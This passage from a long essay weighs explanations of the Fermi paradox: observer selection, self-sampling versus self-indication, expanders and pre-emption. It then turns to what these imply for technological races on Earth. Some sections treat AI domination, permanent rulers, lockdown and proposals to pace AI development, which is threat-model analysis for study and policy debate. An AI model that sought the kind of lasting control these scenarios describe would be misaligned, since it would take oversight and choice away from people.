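The calculation assumes that one civilisation's fate says nothing about another's. Kaczynski's reply to Kurzweil was that the same process destroys all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some process stops every civilisation without exception, and that otherwise each has its separate 0.1% chance of escape. The chance of silence becomes

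0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−N × q).

With 10,000 civilisations, the chance that none escapes is just over 10%, about 2,000 times higher than before. With 100 million, it would still be 10%, because if the process exists, extra civilisations don't add chances of escape.

This answers Kurzweil only if the process has no exceptions, or almost none. A disease that works the same way in every patient and kills 99.9% of them still leaves about ten survivors in every 10,000. If competition ruins civilisations that reliably, q is still 0.001 and the original calculation applies. Kaczynski argued that collapse was highly probable, which is a much weaker claim than the near-certainty he needed.

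Our uncertainty about q helps his case more. If q is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one in 100 million and 1, the chance that all 10,000 civilisations fail is about 47%. Most of that comes from the possibility that q is extremely small, which nobody has evidence for but Kurzweil had no evidence to rule out.

Wright and colleagues say that a theory in which growth leads to collapse should name a mechanism, explain why it prevents colonisation as well as growth, and show why it would work for every species, everywhere and at all times. They find that the "light cage limit", which Colin McInnes proposed in 2002, doesn't meet these requirements.

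McInnes pointed out that a civilisation whose territory grows by a fixed percentage each year would eventually have to expand faster than light to keep up that rate. At 1% a year, this happens when its territory reaches a radius of 300 light-years. He supposed that the civilisation would then either collapse or agree to stop growing. Wright and colleagues answer that settlements so far apart don't share an economy, so some can fail without bringing down the rest. A sphere of that size contains around 400,000 stars, so the collapse would come far too late to keep a civilisation in its home system.

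Like other explanations of the Fermi paradox, races for technological dominance have to leave civilizations unseen, and do so everywhere. The domination argument has a mechanism, but it would work everywhere only if every sufficiently capable AI decided against expansion, and nobody has shown that they would.

Gamma-ray bursts, extremely violent explosions of massive stars, could also affect many civilisations at once, because they might sterilise large parts of a galaxy. They were probably more common when the Milky Way was young and forming stars faster. Milan Ćirković and Branislav Vukotić therefore suggested that these bursts held life back across the galaxy until fairly recently. Many civilisations might then reach our stage at about the same time, which would weaken Hart's objection that such timing would be too great a coincidence. The delay would also explain the silence without a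 race.

### Few civilisations, or one winner

If civilisations are rare, as the estimates of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allow, the race could explain the silence even with far more exceptions. With only ten civilisations in the galaxy's history, there is an even chance of silence if the race stops 14 in every 15. But the race then explains little, because going from 250 billion stars to ten civilisations requires a reduction of more than ten powers of ten, and the race contributes just over one. Wright and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who rescues such an explanation by saying that few civilisations ever arose has nearly accepted Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

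Pre-emption needs only one winner, and the chance that at least one civilisation escapes is

1 − e^(−N × q).

If each of 10,000 civilisations independently has a probability q of 0.001 of escaping its internal race, the chance that at least one escapes is 99.995%, and about ten should. These exceptions ruin internal races as an explanation, but they supply the winner that pre-emption requires, since the first to spread could pre-empt the rest. We would then fail to see that civilisation only if it were too far away for its light to have reached us, or if it used little energy.

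Kurzweil's objection would also apply to the settlements of a quiet winner that spread through the galaxy. If the winner had 100 million settlements, and each had an independent chance of abandoning silence, that chance would have to be below about seven in a billion for it to be more likely than not that they all stayed quiet.

Identical machines might keep to a common policy much more reliably than unrelated species, because their choices would be linked and they could all follow it for the same reason. However, a flaw in the original design could make them all abandon it in the same circumstances.

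## What our own existence shows

Observer selection weakens our evidence about life in the universe. A telephone survey that asks people whether they own a telephone will find that they all do, however rare telephones are. Similarly, we could only find ourselves on a planet that produced observers and that no expanding civilization took first, so we would observe both facts even if such planets were extremely rare.

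Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and the choice of correction can change the relative odds of two explanations for the silence by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, or from a group of them called the reference class. This favours hypotheses in which observers like us make up a large share of the class, however many there are in total. Bostrom formalised and defended the rule. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few*, also sides against its main rival, finding the arguments for that rival flawed or inconclusive.

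The rival is the self-indication assumption, under which our existence is evidence for worlds that contain more observers in our situation, because those worlds had more chances to produce us. Its defenders include the physicist Ken Olum. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) reaches much the same results by asking how likely it is that someone with exactly our memories exists.

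The two rules give different answers to the doomsday argument. Suppose that about 50 billion humans have been born, and compare a future in which 100 billion humans ever live with one in which 100 trillion do. Under self-sampling, the chance of having our place in the order of births is a thousand times higher in the smaller population, so we should expect humanity to end fairly soon. Self-indication starts by giving the larger population a thousand times more weight, which exactly cancels this effect. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects self-indication must accept the doomsday argument and stranger conclusions.

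The usual objection to self-sampling is that nobody knows who belongs in the reference class. For self-indication, it is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who keeps favoring whichever theory has the most observers even as experiments count against it. Brewer and colleagues give an example using Neal's method, in which someone has spent her whole life in a prison cell and has never seen the sky. If she starts out giving every power of ten the same chance for the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, she could conclude from her own existence, with 99.9% confidence, that the fraction is more than one in a thousand.

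### One civilisation or a thousand

Suppose that under hypothesis A, expanders pre-empt nearly everyone else and leave one civilisation like ours in each large region of space. Under hypothesis B, each region has 1,000 civilisations like ours, and an internal race keeps them all at home. Both hypotheses predict an empty sky, and we initially consider them equally likely.

The self-indication assumption favours hypothesis B by 1,000 to 1, because under B there are 1,000 times as many civilisations in our situation. The self-sampling assumption, applied only to those civilisations, leaves the odds even, because a randomly chosen one would see what we see under either hypothesis.

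Self-sampling gives a different answer if the reference class is wider. Suppose that under A the expanders have 999,999 settlements in each region, each with as many people as a civilisation like ours. If those people count, almost nobody under A is in our position, and self-sampling favours B by a million to one. Suppose instead that we leave them out and include every generation of the civilisations that stay at home. Under B, 99% of those people might live after the race is over, while under A the expanders might arrive before any of these later generations are born. Self-sampling would then favour A, because our position would be typical under A and rare under B.

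| Reference class | Share in our situation under A | Share in our situation under B | Odds from self-sampling | Odds from self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations at our stage | 100% | 100% | Even | 1,000 to 1 for B |
| Those, plus the expanders' settlements | One in a million | 100% | 1,000,000 to 1 for B | 1,000 to 1 for B |
| All generations of civilisations that stay at home | 100% | 1% | 100 to 1 for A | 1,000 to 1 for B |

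The last column is the same for every reference class because self-indication multiplies the fraction of the class in our situation by the size of the class, which gives the number of observers in our situation.

Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class doesn't matter as long as it is large enough for the question. Someone born in Wales who wants to know what share of the United Kingdom's population is Welsh must treat herself as a random pick from at least that whole population. Similarly, asking whether expanders make up most of the universe's population seems to require a class that includes them, which would favour B. But this argument works only if the expanders are observers, and they might be machines without experience.

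Their own method combines the chance that somebody like us exists with the chance that we would turn out to be that person. They find that our existence shows little about how common life is, beyond the fact that observers were reasonably likely to arise somewhere. If there are n suitable sites and each has a chance r of producing observers, the evidence supports each value of r in proportion to

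1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With a million sites, this probability is 0.1% if r is one in a billion, 63% if r is one in a million, and practically 100% if r is one in a thousand. So our existence is strong evidence against the lowest value but barely distinguishes between the other two.

### Katja Grace's argument for a filter ahead

Grace (2010) applied self-indication to the Great Filter in a blog post, *SIA doomsday*. Let p be the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and s the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand. The silence limits only the product p × s, so it is equally consistent with p being one in a billion and s one in ten, or with p being one in ten and s one in a billion. The second case has 100 million times as many civilisations like ours, so self-indication favours it by 100 million to one. Most of the filter would then lie ahead of us.

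Hanson had himself used self-indication to help explain why time seems to run in one direction. In *Very Bad News* he accepted that Grace had shown that self-indication "implies doom" if there is a Great Filter. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Katja Grace*, she found in a longer work that self-sampling and Neal's method also imply larger filters ahead. This makes sense for self-sampling if the reference class includes later generations, since we would be unusually early members of any civilisation that went on to fill a galaxy.

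A critic who at first accepted Grace's argument later objected that it leaves out the date. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so self-indication should favour worlds with many civilisations like ours at this date. Those include worlds where something held life back until recently, as Ćirković and Vukotić suggested gamma-ray bursts did. In such worlds, many civilisations could exist now without any filter ahead of them.

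*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* objects that self-indication may support the idea that we are simulated even more strongly than it supports a late filter. A civilisation that spread between galaxies could simulate far more people in our situation than could ever live on real planets. If we accept self-indication, we should then expect to be in one of those simulations, and we could infer little about real civilisations from the empty sky. One reply is that our choices matter much more if we aren't simulated, so in practice we should give that possibility extra weight. That may be good advice about how to act, but it doesn't make a late filter more likely.

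In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) calculated how much self-indication should change our expectations. Let q be the share of civilisations at our stage that later expand between galaxies. If we are very uncertain how often civilisations reach our stage, the new probability of each value of q is the old one divided by q, rescaled so that the total is 1. For example, someone who initially thought q was equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/2,000 should now favour 1/2,000 by 1,000 to 1.

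If a civilisation has to get past several independent obstacles, the same correction applies to each. Self-indication therefore makes an internal race a more likely obstacle, but also natural disasters, engineering problems and lack of interest in leaving. In Olson and Ord's model, searches of the sky can't reverse the pessimism about q, and only our own successful expansion would.

The correction for speed is even larger, because slower expanders leave more room for civilisations like ours. Here the old probability is divided by the cube of the speed v, as a share of the speed of light. If we start with even odds between top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed, self-indication favours the slower one by 729 to 1. But slow expanders should also be easier to see before they arrive. If a survey would notice a fraction F of the visible ones and finds none, the divisor becomes

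v³ + F × (1 − v³).

The odds for the slower speed fall to about 67 to 1 if F is 1%, and to less than 2 to 1 if F is 50%. Olson and Ord don't estimate F for the searches astronomers have done.

They propose a test of self-indication, which predicts that very fast spaceflight will turn out to be surprisingly hard. They mention Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes at 20% of light speed. Its success would be only weak evidence against self-indication, because a tiny probe that flies past a star is much easier to build than one that stops and copies itself.

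### How common fast expanders can be

In a footnote to *Space races*, Sandberg remarks that if civilisations pre-empt one another, any civilisation that exists has evidence that expanders don't arise very often, at least if they are fast. He credits Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, where Olson says that aggressive expansion must be rare to fit what we observe. If an average of N expanders have started in our past light cone, and they travel at a share v of light speed, the share of space that none has reached is

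e^(−N × v³).

When N is ten, expanders travelling at 10% of light speed leave 99% of space untouched, while those travelling at 99% leave only 0.006%. We can therefore infer little from our survival about how often slow expanders arise.

How strongly our existence counts against fast expanders depends on which rule we use. Under self-indication, less untouched space means fewer civilisations like ours, so our existence counts against a large N. Under self-sampling over civilisations that nobody has reached, our survival alone is not evidence, because every member of that class has survived. Our date matters instead, because the more common expanders are, the earlier most of those civilisations must live. Olson used this kind of self-sampling in earlier work, and the results depend on how many civilisations will arise in the far future, for example around small, long-lived stars.

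Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, switched to self-indication, which avoids that problem. If we start by allowing almost any frequency of civilisations, the chance that at least one expander is visible is 1 − v³, and the expected number visible is 1/v³ − 1, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, there is an 87.5% chance of seeing at least one, with seven expected. At 80%, the chance is about even. We have seen none, which suggests that expanders are very fast, hard to recognise or unable to cross between galaxies, or that self-indication is the wrong rule. Olson considers self-indication the weakest part of the argument.

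One forum writer combined self-indication with a detailed model of the universe to see how this would change the conclusions of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. The model multiplies the chances that life begins on an Earth-like planet, that intelligence follows, and that an intelligent species sends probes to other galaxies. The writer deliberately starts from a very low median for the origin of life, once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, with the same enormous spread as the original paper.

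In this model, the probes travel at 80% of light speed and stop every 300 million years to get back up to speed. About 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have produced an expander that reached us by now. If each has a chance f of doing so, the chance that none has is (1 − f)^(1.7 × 10¹⁶), which practically rules out any f above 10⁻¹⁵. The self-indication assumption favours higher values of f, because more planets with intelligent life would mean more civilisations like ours. With this assumption included, the median estimate of f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, so we should have expected about 0.7 expanders to have reached us.

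The writer then simulated how civilisations would spread until 60 billion years after the Big Bang. Averaged over the likely values of f, expanders from Earth get to only 5% of the space within their reach before anyone else does. Without them, others would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the rest would have stayed empty. With different assumptions about planets and travel, the share that others would have taken ranges from roughly 50% to 80%.

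The writer prefers anthropic decision theory, which gives more weight to possible worlds in which more copies of us face the same decision, but doesn't treat our existence as evidence that civilisations are common. For people who want to do the most good in total, it leads to the same choices as self-indication.

But the model can't test whether internal races keep civilisations at home, because it leaves out worlds where fewer than one civilisation in 10,000 expands. It excludes them on the grounds that we could do little about the distant future there. Self-indication favours these worlds most, and they include hypothesis B if its races keep nearly every civilisation at home.

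### Does selection rescue Berezin's argument?

Berezin explains our survival by the same kind of selection. We see an empty sky only if no expander has reached us and we can't see any on their way. For an average of ten expanders in our past light cone, the table lists the chance that none has reached us alongside the earlier figures for seeing none.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Chance that none has reached us | Chance that we then see none |
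|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.07% | 7% |
| 99% | 0.006% | 74% |

The two chances in each row multiply to about 0.005%, whatever the speed. Under self-sampling, Berezin has to explain only the last column. He can ignore the middle column because nobody like us exists in places that expanders have reached. Under self-indication, he has to explain the middle column too, because a universe with less untouched space contains fewer civilisations like ours.

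Even if expanders are very fast, we still need to explain why we exist so late. *Annihilating aliens & Rare Earth suggest early filter*, a forum post, points out that an infinite universe would always have some untouched space. But the number of places and dates from which an expander could have reached us grows with the fourth power of the universe's age. Suppose expanders start at a constant rate, and an average of one would have reached any given place after 5 billion years. After 13.8 billion years, the average is 58, so there was more than a trillion trillion times as much untouched space at 5 billion years as there is now. A civilisation should then expect to live in a much younger universe than ours.

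The difference would be smaller if few civilisations could arise early on, as in Hanson and colleagues' model. But that depends on how life develops, and Berezin can't infer it from observer selection. Selection explains why we aren't in a region that expanders have overrun, but not why expanders are rare enough to have left a region like ours untouched for so long.

*Annihilating aliens* suggests that this rarity comes from a filter behind us, meaning that few civilisations get this far. If young civilisations were common and nearly all of them failed later, we should see some at our stage, and we don't. A reader of the post objected that our telescopes could detect a civilisation like ours only from a few light-years away. That seems a strong objection, because the galaxy could contain many such civilisations without our noticing.

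The post's argument uses self-sampling, with young civilisations as the reference class. Another reader asked why we weren't born among the far larger population of an expanding civilisation. The author thought such descendants probably don't belong in our reference class, but admitted having little reason to trust that intuition. The author was also unsure how self-indication would change the argument, but expected it to favour a universe full of young civilisations, as in Grace's argument. In that case the filter could still lie ahead of us, and a race within each civilisation could be part of it.

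## What the silence implies for technological races on Earth

A race within each civilisation could be part of a filter that still lies ahead of us, but other explanations for the silence would imply different dangers. The table shows what each explanation would mean for humans if it were the main reason we see nobody.

| Main reason for the silence | What it would mean for us | What we should worry about |
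|---|---|---|
| The first expander prevents later ones | We may become that expander | Whose aims spread, and which later civilisations never arise |
| Older powers suppress newcomers | Something we do may provoke them | Launching self-replicating probes, and perhaps broadcasting |
| Internal races end in lockdown | A permanent ruler probably lies ahead | Giving anyone total control |
| Internal races end in ruin | A disaster probably lies ahead, before we settle other stars | Letting the race continue |
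| Life or intelligence is rare | Nothing in particular about races | Whatever other evidence about races suggests |
| Settlement leaves gaps | Colonies may fail or lose interest | Little that concerns races on Earth |

Under pre-emption, humans could be the ones who do the harm. A race on Earth would make this more likely, because groups afraid of losing the stars to rivals have a reason to leave before anyone has considered what their expansion would prevent.

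Lockdown and ruin leave the same empty sky but call for nearly opposite precautions. People who fear ruin may want an authority strong enough to stop a dangerous race, which is the kind of authority that people who fear lockdown want to prevent. Even if we were certain that the filter lies ahead, we wouldn't know which of the two to fear.

Ćirković writes in *Fermi's Paradox* that the correct answer to the paradox is certain to reveal something about humanity's future. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about our survival. Both could be right, because Ćirković is describing what we would learn from an answer we don't have.

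### Why life on Mars would be bad news

*Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) explains how evidence of past life on Mars could change what we expect of humanity's future. If a probe found fossils there of extinct bacteria that arose independently of life on Earth, we would know that life had begun twice around one star. It would then probably have begun millions of times across the galaxy, so the difficulty of starting life couldn't explain why we see no other civilizations. The filter would have to come later, and more of it might lie ahead of us. This reasoning holds even though the bacteria died out, because it depends only on life having started.

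Bostrom also argues that a collapse that sets a civilisation back by a thousand years isn't enough to be a future filter, because a civilisation could suffer a thousand such collapses and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids don't qualify either, because they strike at random and would spare some civilisations. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. His list of possible disasters includes a permanent totalitarian regime as well as extinction, so a race within a civilisation could qualify if it ended in either.

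Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested whether Bostrom's argument follows from probability theory. They let r be the chance that a suitable planet produces simple life, s the chance that this life leads to a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to become visible across the universe. With N planets, we should expect

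N × r × s × q

visible civilisations, and the silence suggests that this number is at most about 1. Finding life elsewhere is evidence for a high r, so s or q should be lower than we thought. But this depends on what we believed about the three chances beforehand. The next table applies their model, with three different starting beliefs, to 10²² planets.

| Starting belief about r, s and q | Expected q given the silence | Expected q after also finding simple life on one planet |
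|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated, with every power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ equally likely | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| Equal to one another, with every power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ equally likely | One in 5 billion | One in 43 million |

In the second row, the discovery hardly matters, because s could easily be small enough to explain the silence by itself. In the third row, it is good news, because if life starts easily in our universe, the later steps are easier too. Verendel and Häggström consider this belief too extreme, but they show that a slightly less rigid version has the same effect. Even in this row the discovery isn't very comforting, since it raises q about a hundredfold and still leaves us almost no chance.

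Like Bostrom, they don't count our own existence as evidence about r and s. Counting it under the self-indication assumption would change the odds exactly as if astronomers had found another civilisation at our stage. In the first row, that would cut the expected q to about 10⁻¹⁹, in line with Grace's pessimistic conclusion. But even a tiny q wouldn't show that races stop civilisations, because q covers everything that could stop a civilisation after our stage.

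### Choosing which domination prevails

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* uses the silence to advise people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Much of this work tries to produce machines that help humans follow their own ambitions and leave the future open. The author argues that if such machines reliably led to lasting prosperity, we would see signs of other civilizations. Anyone who hopes for a good future without domination should therefore bear "a very heavy burden of proof". The author thinks a more realistic goal is to influence which form of domination wins, by making coercion more likely than eradication and making the coercive regime more humane, stable and predictable.

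This advice requires lockdown to be the cause of the silence. Suppose that work on non-dominating AI would raise the chance of a good future by an amount d, but by nothing if races always end in lockdown. If we give universal lockdown a 10% chance before considering the empty sky, the work is worth 0.9 × d on average. With Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, the empty sky raises the probability of lockdown to 18%, and the work is still worth 0.82 × d. With Kipping's evidence that life starts quickly, it is worth 0.59 × d. Those reductions might justify moving some effort to the author's goal, but they don't justify treating work on non-dominating AI as nearly hopeless. The reductions are also too large if anything else could guarantee an empty sky, because the silence would then be weaker evidence for lockdown.

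The author also infers what must happen from what usually happens. Even if nearly every civilisation ended in lockdown, we should expect the same of a particular civilisation only if we knew nothing else about it. Doctors who know that a disease has killed every untreated patient still don't know whether a new treatment works. Bostrom would presumably reply that we have no reason to expect better luck than others had. If they saw the same empty sky and took precautions, their precautions failed too. That is a serious reply, but it applies only if there were many such civilisations, which is the point in dispute.

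According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, what is rational for an AI depends on its goals. If so, a civilisation's future depends partly on the goals it gives its AIs, and researchers can learn more about those goals by studying the AIs than by observing other stars.

Following the advice would be dangerous if the author is wrong about what the silence means, because researchers who expected domination anyway might build a permanent ruler that nobody needed. If the author is right, researchers who ignore the advice would lose a chance to make an inevitable ruler kinder. They can't judge from the silence how good that chance is, because humane and cruel rulers who stay at home would look the same from Earth.

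### An economist's case for building AI faster

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the silence. He argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be a machine, and that it could threaten our existence either by attacking out of suspicion, as in the dark forest, or by taking our resources in a race to colonise the galaxy.

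He illustrates the dark forest with a simple game. Earth decides whether to broadcast, and an alien civilisation that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. Every peaceful outcome is worth 0 to both sides. A strike is worth −1 to Earth and a positive amount δ to the attacker, because it removes a possible future enemy. Since δ is greater than 0, the alien strikes if it hears a broadcast, so Earth does best to keep quiet.

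The result follows from the game's payoffs, in which contact is worthless and a strike never exposes the attacker. Naudé himself warns that humans may be projecting their own rivalries onto machines, which might instead cooperate or avoid one another.

He recommends that we develop AI faster, so that it can detect and resist alien machines. He also recommends more research on the Fermi paradox, and wants economies to keep growing until we can spread into the galaxy. Meanwhile, he thinks it may be wise to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, though that would be hard to do while expanding rapidly.

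The case for building AI quickly is weak even if the threat from alien AI is real. Naudé cites an estimate by Hanson that we should meet an expanding civilisation in around 500 million years. If a hostile machine were equally likely to arrive in any of those years, building our own AI ten years later would add one chance in 50 million of meeting it unprepared. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from our own AI by more than that. Naudé argues that without advanced AI we may eventually lose to somebody else's, but that is only a reason to build it eventually. In a companion paper, he calls existential risk from AI "still science fiction", although he thinks economists should study it.

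Garrett takes the same silence as a reason for strict worldwide regulation of AI, although he fears this may be impossible because some nations will want to bend the rules. He and Naudé disagree because they start with different beliefs about AI and other civilizations. The silence is consistent with both sets of beliefs, so it can't settle which policy is best.

### Judging races without the sky

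People can study directly whether one group on Earth could dominate all the others. The arguments about growth, copying and trade would stay the same if astronomers discovered that the galaxy is full of civilizations.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. That counts against the idea that the leader in a race will always use its advantage to shut others out. But atomic bombs can't be used to make more bombs, so this is weaker evidence about a technology that speeds up its own development.

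The writer on space governance who estimated how fast a Dyson swarm could grow has also guessed where a lasting winner would emerge. The writer thinks about 70% of the long-term future depends on the contest on Earth, through control of the most powerful AI or of self-copying machines, about 30% on the contest for the Sun's energy, and almost none on contests between stars. These probabilities are subjective, and the writer has since said that the contest for the Sun may not matter much. They are based on judgements about growth and first-mover advantages, not on the Fermi paradox. If they are even roughly right, precautions have to come early, because the writer thinks work on a Dyson swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060.

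### Remedies and what they cost

The same writer is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, but also thinks a single winner would probably do something awful. Most proposed remedies are meant to prevent both outcomes.

People could agree on rules before settlers lose contact with one another, such as bans on torturing digital minds and on weapons that can destroy whole star systems. The means of enforcement would have to travel with the settlers, and every colony would inherit the mistakes of the people who wrote the rules. Holding all the colonies to one set of rules could also produce a galaxy-wide tyranny, and groups that disliked the rules would have a reason to leave before the rules took effect.

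Ord has recommended a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out its moral aims before it spreads to the stars. Waiting would lose only a tiny share of what humanity could reach, although Naudé cites Bostrom's estimate that each century of delay in colonising our supercluster loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives. The reachability horizon shrinks by about one light-year per year, so with a horizon 13 billion light-years away, 10,000 years of reflection would put about two millionths of the reachable volume out of range. The larger problem is that everyone has to wait. A government able to stop all departures for 10,000 years might never give up that power, which would turn the reflection into the lockdown that people feared.

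Countries could also share control of resources in space. One writer on space governance suggests starting with asteroid mining, orbital factories and space-based solar power, because rules for Dyson swarms will probably develop from the rules for those industries. American law and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration led by the United States, already allow companies to mine asteroids, although many people argue that the Outer Space Treaty forbids it. Sharing would make these projects less profitable and require inspections in places that are hard to observe. It would also leave several owners with enormous amounts of power, which makes a monopoly less likely but gives more people the means to start a disaster that spreads.

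The last remedy is to slow the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies, including his own firm Anthropic, slow down to gain perhaps "an extra year or two" for safety work, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of rival companies supported Amodei, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself.

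Slowing everyone by the same factor wouldn't by itself change who wins, because in Davidson's formula the leader's share depends on how much its output has grown, not on how long the growth took. But a slower race would give rivals more time to copy the leader and safety researchers more time to work. It would also delay any benefits of the technology, and anyone who secretly refused to slow down would gain on those who complied.

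All these remedies need somebody to enforce them, and an enforcer strong enough to stop every rival could take the prize itself. Let w be the chance that an unregulated race ends with one permanent ruler, m the chance that the enforcer becomes that ruler, and f the chance that an honest enforcer fails to restrain the race. If any permanent ruler would be equally bad, creating the enforcer helps only if

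m + (1 − m) × f × w < w.

If w is 30%, a number made up for illustration, a perfectly effective enforcer is worth having as long as its own chance of taking over is below 30%. If the enforcer fails half the time, that limit drops to about 18%.

Making the enforcer safer usually makes it less effective. Inspectors who can report violations but not shut anything down would find it hard to seize control, but a determined leader could ignore them. A council in which every major power has a veto would be hard for one member to capture, but any member could block action against itself.
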